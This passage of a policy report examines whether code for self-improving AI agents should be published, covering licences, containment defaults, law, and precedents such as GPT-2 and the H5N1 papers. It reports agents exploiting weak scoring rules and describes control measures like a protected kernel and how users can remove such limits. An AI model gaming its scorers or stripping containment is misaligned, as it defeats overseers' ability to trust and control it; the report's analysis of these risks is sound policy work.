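AI companies also publish figures about research automation in their own labs. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

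The figure concerns real work at a leading laboratory, so if it is accurate, it may be a better guide than a benchmark score to how far automation has progressed.

Outsiders can't check the August figure by repeating the measurement, because it depends on internal projects and records. They also can't substitute other rating models to see whether the figure changes. That check would be useful because the raters come from the same company as the model they assess, and a model may overrate work that resembles its own. Such a bias would less easily explain the rapid rise if the rating method stayed the same, since a constant bias would affect both months. The August figure itself could still be well off.

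Sakana AI's estimate of $15 per paper also came from the company itself, but a student and two academics could test it because the program was public. They found it about right. Anthropic could make its own figure easier to check without releasing Claude's weights or its research code. For example, it could publish the rating instructions with a redacted sample of rated tasks, and report how often human experts agreed with the models.

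### Would vetted access give the same benefits?

For exact reruns, gated access for vetted researchers could be better than an open release, because the developer could keep an old model running, pay for the computing time and share logs that are too sensitive to publish.

An approval process would probably work less well for independent criticism. Beel and colleagues didn't need Sakana AI's permission to run the program or to publish an unflattering evaluation. Their programmer was an undergraduate, and lovkush was a blogger with a question about one sentence in a report. A process that favours established safety researchers might have turned both of them away, and a blogger probably wouldn't have applied just to check a few files.

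The terms would also have to let approved researchers alter the system. Roesner and Kohno changed the DGM's models and one of its internal prompts to study how planted flaws spread. They could not have done much of that work through a service that let them submit tasks but hid the code. Researchers would also need the right to publish without the developer's approval, since the developer has an interest in the result.

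A good programme that gives vetted researchers access to the code could therefore support most planned safety studies, but it would miss many of the unplanned checks that open code makes possible. Developers can preserve some of those checks by publishing the parts that help outsiders verify a result while restricting access to the search code. With complete logs, for instance, anyone could look for cheating or regrade the runs. Developers would need to screen the logs first, because they can contain enough code and prompts to rebuild part of the system.

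## Can licences, technical defaults or laws limit what a release allows?

Developers who publish code can try to control how others use it by putting conditions in the licence, building protections into the program, or withholding some parts. Governments and model companies can add their own limits. Most of these measures work best on people who already intend to behave well.

### How a behavioural-use licence works

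Copyright law forbids copying or changing someone else's code without permission. A licence grants that permission, and a behavioural-use licence grants it only to users who accept certain limits on what they do with the code. A user who ignores the limits may be infringing copyright or breaking a contract. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) explains that the licensor enforces the terms through a court, arbitration or mediation. The licensor can seek an order to stop the use, or compensation for the damage. Others harmed by the misuse, such as the organisers of a conference flooded with generated papers, normally have no rights under the licence.

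The best-known licences of this kind are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The RAIL initiative began in 2019 and wrote its first licences for source code and end-user software, but developers have since used RAIL licences mainly for models. Sakana AI's licence for the AI Scientist is therefore close to their original purpose.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, describe a website that builds such a licence from ten fixed clauses and up to 15 optional ones. In 14 months, people used it to create 308 licences, nearly half of which covered source code. On average, users chose fewer restrictions for source code than for models.

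Behavioural-use licences fall outside the usual definition of open source. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the Open Source Definition prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavour, so an approved licence such as Apache 2.0 can't ban a particular use. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for the right to run software for any purpose, calls the RAIL licences nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree*. The Open Source Initiative's webinar summary, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, includes a suggestion to call restricted releases "responsible source" and keep "open source" for unrestricted ones.

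The GNU General Public License (GPL), a common open-source licence, forbids anyone redistributing the code from adding restrictions, so developers normally can't merge GPL code into a scaffold whose licence restricts use and publish the result.

### Do people follow these licences?

Many research groups can't afford a custom legal agreement. As McDuff and colleagues pointed out in 2024, they often have to choose between releasing their work without conditions and not releasing it at all. A ready-made licence gives them another option, which they can use long before lawmakers act. McDuff's team also argues that the terms deter misuse even if nobody sues, because companies employ lawyers to check the terms of the software they use. This seems plausible for the AI Scientist's disclosure rule, which is easy for a university or company to follow.

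The number of models with RAIL licences has grown, but their share appears to have fallen. In January 2024, the team counted 41,700 such models on Hugging Face, about 24% of the licensed models in its sample. In the 2025 study, McDuff and colleagues put the share at 12.1%, or roughly 79,000 models, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. These figures are comparable only if the two studies classified licences in the same way.

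Projects that build on a model often drop its licence restrictions. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into more than 136,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. When the model had an AI-specific licence with use restrictions, the project used the same type of licence in only 0.4% of links.

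Some of the dropped terms that Jewitt and colleagues count as violations may be lawful. A project that only names a model and downloads it when someone runs the program doesn't redistribute the model, so it may have no duty to repeat the licence. Most conflicts also looked avoidable, since the team's software could find a compatible licence for 86.4% of those in applications. This suggests that developers overlook licence terms more often than they deliberately ignore them.

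Well-known organisations neglect even simpler conditions. Permissive licences require people who pass on a work to include the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only seven of 462 AI artefacts that leading organisations on Hugging Face had labelled with such licences included both. None of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 did. These licences don't restrict use, but a use restriction can't deter anyone if it is left out in the same way.

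### Can a developer enforce them?

As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sought damages or a court order over its terms of use (*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2024). Companies had only suspended some accounts. The terms of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, prohibit harassment, yet people used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent, and no private lawsuit followed. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the owners of websites that misused open models.

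Henderson and Lemley think companies may not sue over licence violations because they could lose. Copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights, so there may be nothing to license. This objection is much weaker for agent code because courts recognise copyright in source code. Sakana AI therefore has a firmer basis for its licence than a company that publishes only weights.

Other objections also apply to code. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports the argument that these licences don't oblige recipients to enforce the terms against people further down the chain, and that the original developer can't sue those people either. Critics also say the restrictions are too vague to enforce. In *Vague No Ops*, a reply to one such critic, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) asks which legal rule would make a vague licence term void, but agrees that the RAIL licences have gaps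 in how enforcement would work.

Detecting a licence violation may be harder than winning a case over it. Scanning tools can detect a copy of licensed code but may not reveal what someone does with it, and McDuff's team calls tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". If someone uses the AI Scientist on a private computer to write a paper and submits it without disclosing that, Sakana AI can see only the paper and would have to show that its program wrote it.

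Henderson and Lemley would prefer statutes to separate good uses from bad ones, partly because private terms can discourage honest research and competition. Until such statutes exist, a licence like Sakana AI's is an easy way to influence careful institutions, though someone running a paper mill would risk little by ignoring it.

### When the agent rewrites the licensed code

A self-improving agent changes the code that its licence covers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) examines a related problem with *copyleft*, a licence condition that keeps modified versions under the same terms. Copyleft used to work partly because rewriting a large program took more effort than following the licence, but AI coding tools have made rewriting much easier.

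Hatta's main example is chardet, a Python library that identifies how a text file encodes its characters. In March 2026, its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, used an AI coding agent to rewrite the library in about five working days. He released the new version under a permissive licence instead of the old copyleft one. A comparison tool measured less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well to claim an independent rewrite. No court has ruled on the dispute, and Hatta treats it as unresolved.

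Hatta reasons that if copyleft can't control AI rewriting of ordinary software, it certainly can't control a future AI system that rewrites its own code. But copyleft is easier to apply to the DGM than to chardet, because the DGM's agents edit existing files instead of starting again. A child agent keeps most of its parent's text, so the two are easy to connect.

The connection becomes harder to see over many generations. Suppose each generation replaces a random 10% of the lines. The share of the original lines left after $n$ generations is

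$$0.9^n$$

which is 35% after ten generations, 12% after 20 and about 1.3% after 41. Real edits aren't random, and line counts are not the same measure as structural overlap. Copyright law also sets no percentage at which a licence stops applying, so a long series of edited copies might still count as derived from the original. But the licensor would need evidence of that history. The DGM's archive records it, and a user who publishes only the final agent and deletes the archive removes the best proof.

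A second difficulty is that the agent's own additions may belong to nobody. US copyright protects only human authorship, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* notes that AI-generated outputs are therefore less likely to qualify. As these additions replace the human-written code, the licensor would have rights over less and less of the program.

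A licence should hold up better for the search code than for a heavily evolved agent, because the DGM's agents can't edit the search code. Anyone who keeps running the original search is still using text the developers wrote.

Hatta proposes using *reproducible builds*, in which anyone can start from the declared inputs and obtain an identical result. A new DGM search would not repeat the old one, but someone with the recorded edits could reapply them in order, without calling a model, to confirm where an agent came from. This would help a licensor prove that origin only if users keep and share the records.

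### Which technical defaults can a user remove?

Technical defaults take effect without a lawsuit, but anyone who has the source code can edit most of them out.

| Default | Whom it protects | How a user can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Written warning | Users who read and follow it | Ignore it |
| Optional container | Users who choose to turn it on | Run the program without it |
| Container required to run | All users of the unmodified program | Delete the check from the code |
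| Limits outside the agent's reach | Users, against the agent's own edits | Edit the surrounding program |
| Limits on the developer's server | The developer and the public | Cannot, without breaking into the server or rebuilding the system |

The released systems use the first two defaults or, in the DGM's case, include a container in the normal setup. The *Infinity Machine*, which independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan built in 2026, has much stricter limits. Its agent can propose changes to its prompts, tools, skills and working notes, but not to the kernel, a separate program that holds the scoring code, the hidden tests, the archive, the budget and the rules.

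Agents work in containers with a read-only main file system and, by default, no internet access. The containers hold no kernel code or passwords. Once a run reaches its spending cap, normally $4, it ends at the agent's next call to the model. Ganesan added the cap after a single run cost $7.15.

The kernel rejects any proposed self-edit that touches a protected file or changes more than 12 files. Otherwise, it tests the edited agent on two sets of tasks and accepts the edit only if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the current agent's. A person must first review any edit that raises a score by more than 0.3, since such a large gain may be a sign of cheating.

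Only one edit that the system had written for itself went through this test. It raised the score on the first set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the cost, so the kernel rejected it. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a container, though he didn't search the logs systematically for one. The design is promising, but one rejected edit is too little evidence to judge how it would handle hundreds.

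Protecting the scoring code also doesn't make the scores right. Agents exploited weak scoring rules four times. In one run without human involvement, the system wrote a test that ranked solutions in the wrong order, and none of its automatic checks caught the mistake.

The kernel is off limits only to the agent. Ganesan fixed its bugs and replaced some of its search strategies by hand, and another operator could just as easily raise the spending cap or turn on internet access. The paper doesn't list the system's own code among the published materials, so there is no evidence yet of what other people would do with it.

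Defaults still help prevent accidents, because many users never change them. A program that won't start outside a container would protect someone who skipped the instructions, though it would barely slow down someone who wanted to remove the check and could ask a coding agent to do it.

### Options between full release and secrecy

Developers can impose a firmer limit by withholding something.

**Paper only.** People who want the system have to rebuild it. This stops casual users, but coding agents make rebuilding cheaper.

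**Redacted code.** The developers leave out selected parts. For a self-improving agent, these could be the search code and the best evolved agents.

**Delayed release.** The developers publish the code later. If they wait $D$ months and another group needs $R$ months to build a good substitute, the delay keeps the capability from the public for only

$$\min(D,R)$$

months. With $R$ at about four months, as in the case of AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, a year's delay would gain little more than a four-month one. Even a short delay can be useful if the developers have something to do in that time, such as fixing a flaw or warning a company whose software is at risk.

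In a **staged release**, developers publish the system in steps and watch for harm between steps, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. They might start with the paper and logs, then add a finished agent, and publish the search code last. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration raised the idea of making staged release mandatory for open-weight models.

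Releasing code in stages works only if the developers can observe how people use each part, which is rarely possible once the code has been downloaded. A more capable model may also come out between two stages, and the developers will then have observed a weaker system than the one people will run next.

Under **gated access**, the developers admit only approved users. If the system runs on the developers' server, they can record what users do and withdraw access. If approved users download the code instead, a single leak has much the same effect as an open release.

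### What model providers can do

A company that runs a model can refuse service to a user, whatever the scaffold's licence allows. Many AI companies also forbid customers from using a model's output to build competing models, which could affect agents that retrain their own weights. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce such terms, but a company can close an account without going to court.

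The provider first has to recognise the misuse. Most of a self-improving agent's requests look like ordinary programming, such as reading a file, fixing a bug or running a test. A determined user can also spread the work across several accounts.

Open-weight models remove this control, because users don't need an account that a provider could close. Large models may require rented computers, so cloud companies could still refuse some users. Someone whose hardware can run the model doesn't need a cloud company either.

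### What current law covers

The main AI laws mostly regulate foundation models, the companies that train them, or AI systems in use, and were not written with agent code in mind.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What it attaches to | Effect on publishing agent code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties still to apply | General-purpose models and AI systems on the market or in use | Mostly exempt under a free and open-source licence |
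| US Export Administration Regulations | In force | Software and technology sent abroad or shared with foreign nationals | Generally none once the code is public |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above a computing threshold | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | None |

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption ends if someone puts the system on the market or into service for a high-risk or prohibited purpose, or in a way that triggers the Act's transparency rules. Those rules cover systems that generate text, so the exemption applies less clearly to the AI Scientist than to the DGM. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

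The Act also generally requires suppliers to a high-risk AI system to agree in writing to give the system's provider information and technical help. It exempts people who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A scaffold fits the description of an exempt component fairly well. But a behavioural-use licence might not count as free and open-source, so a developer who adds use restrictions could lose the Act's open-source exemptions.

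Developers of open-weight models get a narrower exemption. They can skip some documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ operations.

*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that open-source generative AI should meet the same standards as proprietary systems, with an exception for genuine non-commercial research under strict conditions. That exception might not cover the AI Scientist or the DGM, because Sakana AI, a company, helped develop both.

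US export rules generally don't apply to published software, meaning software that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. Posting code on a public website counts as publishing it, although some encryption software has special rules. Code shared privately with a few foreign researchers doesn't count as published. Gated access may therefore need more legal checks than an open release, though much ordinary software requires no export licence either way.

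California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a foundation model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow a similar approach. The DGM's search involved no model training, so its computation doesn't count toward the thresholds in these laws.

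### Company safety frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have voluntary frameworks that set thresholds for AI research automation. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the "High" level at a model that helps every researcher about as much as a skilled mid-career research engineer would. The "Critical" level is, roughly, fully automated AI research. Google DeepMind sets levels for how far its models speed up or automate AI research.

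OpenAI's framework also covers the company's own agents if they substantially extend what its models can do, so a scaffold that OpenAI built could trigger an assessment. But none of the three frameworks binds a university group that publishes a scaffold, even if the scaffold calls an OpenAI model.

This creates a gap if an outside scaffold makes a model much better at AI research after the company has assessed it. The company can narrow the gap by testing its models in the best public scaffolds as well as its own. An open release makes that easier because the company can download the code and run the test itself.

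## How have earlier decisions to withhold research turned out?

The estimate that other groups can rebuild a withheld agent in about four months comes from a single pair of AI systems. Researchers in AI, virology and computer security have withheld results before, and enough time has passed to judge some of those decisions.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but the company published only a version with 124 million. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explains that it withheld the larger models because people might have used them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The company made this decision itself and did not need outside approval to release the larger models later.

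OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 over the next nine months. The last one appeared on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions, and OpenAI published the scores in *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text (out of 10) |
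|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Measured by how credible the model's text was, the final stage of the delay protected very little. The full model's text scored only 0.19 points higher than text from a model that was already public, and OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

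In August, OpenAI said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a full-size version, and some were holding back on purpose. Hugging Face copied the staged approach, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington with its own text generator, Grover. But later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a full-size copy, with 1.5 billion parameters. A model of that size was therefore unavailable to the public for about six months rather than nine. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

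In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also conceded that it couldn't know about every threat, and that determined groups could replicate a language model without waiting for a release.

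Criminals may have stayed away because of the delay, or because a text generator from 2019 wasn't much use to them. The second explanation seems more likely, since a full-size copy had been public for more than two months by then, but OpenAI's observations aren't enough to tell which is right.

The delay gave researchers time to study the model. OpenAI, for example, built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged it too inaccurate to use alone. Jack Clark, the company's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

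A staged release also fails if someone leaks the next stage. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### MIRI's policy of not publishing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of keeping advanced AI safe, adopted a much stricter policy in 2018. In *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

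Soares argued that nobody can reliably predict where a theoretical insight will lead, and gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic puts bounds on the error in a computer's calculations but doesn't speed them up. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a picture, but it was central to the discovery of the neural networks that can. Everyone should have MIRI's work if it turned out like interval arithmetic, but if it turned out like probability theory, it might also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI couldn't tell in advance, so it chose to wait to publish, possibly for a long time.

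His other reasons had less to do with danger. Writing up half-formed ideas took time, and few outsiders found them useful. Researchers had also noticed that they avoided ideas that might be risky to share, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where nobody expected to publish.

Soares expected withholding research to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get scientific feedback and persuade donors, and it would have to spend effort on keeping secrets. Researchers elsewhere would miss out on useful ideas or waste time rediscovering them.

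Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the main project behind the policy had "largely failed". The project's goal was to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and control than today's machine learning. Soares didn't know whether to blame the institute's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory, and he didn't mention secrecy as a cause.

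Outsiders can't judge how MIRI's decision to withhold its research turned out, because they never saw the work. If MIRI had published it, critics might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, or they might have ignored the work, as Soares says most machine-learning researchers ignored MIRI's earlier papers. Outsiders also can't tell whether withholding the research kept a dangerous idea from spreading.

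MIRI kept its funding, at least at first, despite fears that secrecy would reduce it. In 2020 it received about $6.4 million, mostly from one large donor, Open Philanthropy, and skipped its winter fundraiser. A university group without such a donor would probably find it harder to fund secret research.

MIRI published some other research throughout, including new mathematical models of agents, but warned that this research didn't represent its work as a whole. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), explained in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that the institute had made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023. He also planned to expand the research team so that it could communicate its results better. MIRI seems never to have formally repealed the 2018 policy, but its main work now depends on persuading people in public.

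### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health made H5N1 bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that both papers leave out the details that would let someone recreate the viruses.

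The recommendation wasn't binding, but the NIH endorsed it and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals had agreed in principle to publish redacted versions if the government created a mechanism for access to the missing details. The board was still calling for such a mechanism the following March.

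The board then changed its mind. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), all voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and they voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, so the papers wouldn't help anyone cause harm soon. They also expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and worried that redaction would damage international cooperation.

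The six dissenters concluded that people could misuse Fouchier's results immediately, while surveillance systems were too slow to benefit much from them. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, accused NIH officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to produce a reversal. The NIH replied that it had wanted the most rigorous review possible, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). The specialist board had read the papers, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing, but its members still couldn't agree on how dangerous the information was.

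The Dutch government further delayed publication by insisting that Fouchier needed an export licence, and he at first refused to apply for one. Even so, details of the ferret studies were public by June 2012, about six months after the request to redact them.

Redaction might not have kept the information secret for long. Fouchier said that he and Kawaoka had independently found some of the same mutations. Kawaoka pointed out in Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* that two of the mutations were already circulating in wild viruses. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the papers, but few people have the skills and facilities the work requires.

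The researchers' own pause lasted longer than the delay in publication. In January 2012, 39 leading influenza scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop experiments on modified H5N1 viruses for 60 days (CIDRAP News, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, 2012). They waited a year, and then supported resuming only in countries that had dealt with the safety issues (CIDRAP News, *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, 2013). A pause like this is feasible when a few dozen people lead a field and the work needs special laboratories.

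The dispute also led to earlier oversight. The NSABB argued that dangerous research should be dealt with before it begins rather than when a manuscript is ready. The day before the board reversed itself, the US government introduced a policy requiring agencies to review the risks of the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins.

The rules have changed several times since. A broader policy was about to take effect in May 2025 when the White House ordered a replacement within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came out on 28 July 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026), almost eleven months late.

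The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding work that both makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. An independent body must review borderline proposals before an agency funds them. Journals, however, need only consider stricter review of risky manuscripts. The policy does not cover most purely computational research, even if the software designs new biological agents, unless the proposal includes plans to make one.

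### Why a patch makes delay useful

Computer security researchers routinely withhold findings, with much less controversy. In *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw in a program warns its maker privately and sets a deadline for publishing the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, normally allows 90 days. If the maker releases a patch within that time, the team usually waits 30 days after the patch before publishing, so that users can install it.

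Suppose publication would cause harm $h$ if every affected computer were still vulnerable. If a share $v(D)$ of them is still vulnerable after a delay of $D$ days, the harm from publishing then is roughly

$$h\,v(D)$$

If 80% of computers have the patch by then, publication does about a fifth of the harm it would have done at the start. Without a patch or some other defence, $v(D)$ stays at 1, and delay only postpones the harm.

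The deadline exists because criminals may find the flaw themselves while it is kept secret, and a company that expects permanent silence has little reason to fix it quickly. Withholding details until a patch is ready also doesn't protect users who never install it. In March 2017, Microsoft patched the flaw later used in the WannaCry attack. A hacking group published a tool that exploited it in April, and in May WannaCry spread through computers that still lacked the patch.

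It is hard to keep a secret for long when many companies have to prepare for its release. In 2017, several teams independently discovered Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in computer processors. Chip makers and software companies worked on fixes for about six months, but outsiders began to guess the problem from changes to public code. The details came out in early January 2018, several days ahead of schedule. Most of the preparation was finished by then, so the early leak did less damage than immediate publication would have.

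### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

After GPT-2, OpenAI worked on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups. The Partnership also studied H5N1 and the Meltdown and Spectre disclosures. In Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), it made six recommendations:

- Individual researchers should report the contribution, likely consequences and computing cost of their work, and discuss such consequences openly.
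- Research leaders should review risks early in a project, and praise people who point them out.
- Conferences and journals should assess how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too dangerous to publish.

The Partnership wanted the amount of discussion to match the size of the advance. Researchers reporting a small improvement could cite an existing analysis of the general danger and focus on what their own work adds to it, which is close to the idea of marginal risk. The Partnership also asked researchers to report computing costs, partly because these show how much a malicious group would have to spend to do the same. Zhang and colleagues met part of this request by reporting what the Darwin Gödel Machine's search cost.

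NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had already started some of this. In 2020 it required authors to write a "broader impact statement", and ethics reviewers examined papers that other reviewers had flagged. Its organisers reported rejecting four papers on ethical grounds that year. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that covers societal impact, reproducibility and research ethics. The Partnership noted in its paper that most conferences didn't yet require such reporting.

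NeurIPS adopted measures close to the Partnership's recommendations for conferences, largely before the Partnership published them. The Partnership also worried that review could give people a false sense of security. This is a particular problem for code, because researchers often post it online before reviewers have read the paper. By the time a conference rejects the paper, people may already have downloaded the program.

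### How well do the analogies fit?

Self-improving agent code lacks most of the conditions that made delay useful elsewhere.

| Condition | Software flaw | H5N1 papers | GPT-2 | Self-improving agent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patch | Usually | No quick one | No | Only for particular flaws |
| A responsible recipient | The program's maker | Health agencies and flu laboratories | Selected research partners | Model providers, for some risks |
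| A recognised review body | Coordination centres, which advise | The NSABB, which advised | None | None |
| A small set of capable users | No | Yes | At first | No |

The analogy with software flaws works when something is wrong with the agent itself. For instance, the outdated scores that kept unsafe programs in use can be fixed by testing the programs again. Someone who finds such a flaw can warn the developers privately and give them time to change the code, though that won't repair existing copies. But if the worry is that someone will use a working agent to write malware, no update to the agent will help. The people at risk would have to improve their own defences, and a few months is a short time for that unless they know what to prepare for.

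Deciding whom to warn is also harder. A company such as Anthropic could test an unreleased scaffold with its own models and strengthen its monitoring, but it couldn't do anything about copies that run on open-weight models. For the AI Scientist, the obvious people to warn were conference organisers. Its developers got their permission for the workshop experiment, which gave one workshop a chance to prepare, but the first version of the program had already been public for months.

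No organization plays the NSABB's role for agent code. University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in experiments, so the approval the AI Scientist team got for its peer-review test doesn't show that anyone had assessed the release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model. Researchers could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. A similar board could choose early testers for agent code, but the split vote on Fouchier's paper suggests the board's members would often disagree about the danger.

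The number of people who could cause harm with the code depends on the kind of harm. Thousands of people can run a published agent on a laptop with a paid model account, and a pause among a few dozen leading researchers wouldn't bind them. But only a few companies have the computing power to take full advantage of the code to speed up the training of the most powerful models. If that is the main worry, an agreement among those companies is conceivable, although they also have the strongest commercial reasons to use the code.

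## Should research on recursive self-improvement be published under different rules?

Researchers who publish ordinary machine-learning work usually decide for themselves whether to release the code, and anyone who objects has to show that the release is dangerous. Stricter rules for research on recursive self-improvement would shift that burden to the developers. They might have to get an outside review before a release, leave out the search code, or show that the release adds little risk.

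### The argument for stricter rules

The argument has four premises:

- Improvements may compound, because an agent that is better at improving agents can build a successor that is better still.
- Nobody can reverse a release, since copies stay on other people's computers.
- The harm may fall on people who never agreed to the risk.
- Warning time may be short, so a dangerous system could spread before anyone has measured what it can do.

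If all four hold, waiting for evidence of harm is a poor policy, because the evidence may come too late to act on. Supporters conclude that developers should have to make the case for safety before they publish.

Nearly all published software, including ordinary coding agents and security tools, is impossible to recall and can hurt bystanders. These are good reasons for care, but they aren't specific to self-improvement, so the case for different rules rests on the risks that improvements will compound and that there will be little warning.

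Whether improvements compound depends on how the gains change from round to round. Suppose the first round adds $a$ points and each later round adds $r$ times as much as the one before. After $n$ rounds the total gain is

$$a\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If the first round adds 10 points and each later round adds $r$ times as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 50 points when $r$ is 0.8. When $r$ is 1.2 and the scale has no ceiling, ten rounds add about 260 points.

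Theorists have long disagreed about which case is more likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement could set off an intelligence explosion, while the AI researcher François Chollet expects diminishing returns (*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the dynamics poorly understood. The process could stall if developers can't produce good enough feedback fast enough, or if each further round needs far more resources. Physical steps such as making better chips would also slow it down. The paper proposes looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would predict from a loop's early rounds where its gains will level off.

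### Do current systems meet the premises?

SICA's gains appear uneven rather than steadily compounding. On a sample of 50 SWE-bench tasks, Robeyns and colleagues recorded scores of 17% at the start, 47% after nine rounds, 27% after 13 and 53% after 14. They also found that a poor early idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, led to more ideas of the same kind.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an AI agent can get better at making improvements. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses a fixed procedure to choose each improvement, whereas a hyperagent can change how it chooses.

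Zhang and colleagues first let hyperagents evolve on two tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the evolved meta agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent stayed fixed and had 50 attempts to improve the same basic task agent. The original meta agent had a median gain of zero over five runs. The evolved ones raised grading accuracy by 0.62, close to the 0.67 scored by a human-built grader. The evolved agents had acquired general methods, such as keeping notes between rounds and tracking which changes had helped.

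This experiment, in the November 2026 version of the paper, addresses a complaint in the October audit that the two parts of the program had been moved to the new task together. Still, the basic task agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning that format. The original meta agent was also deliberately simple.

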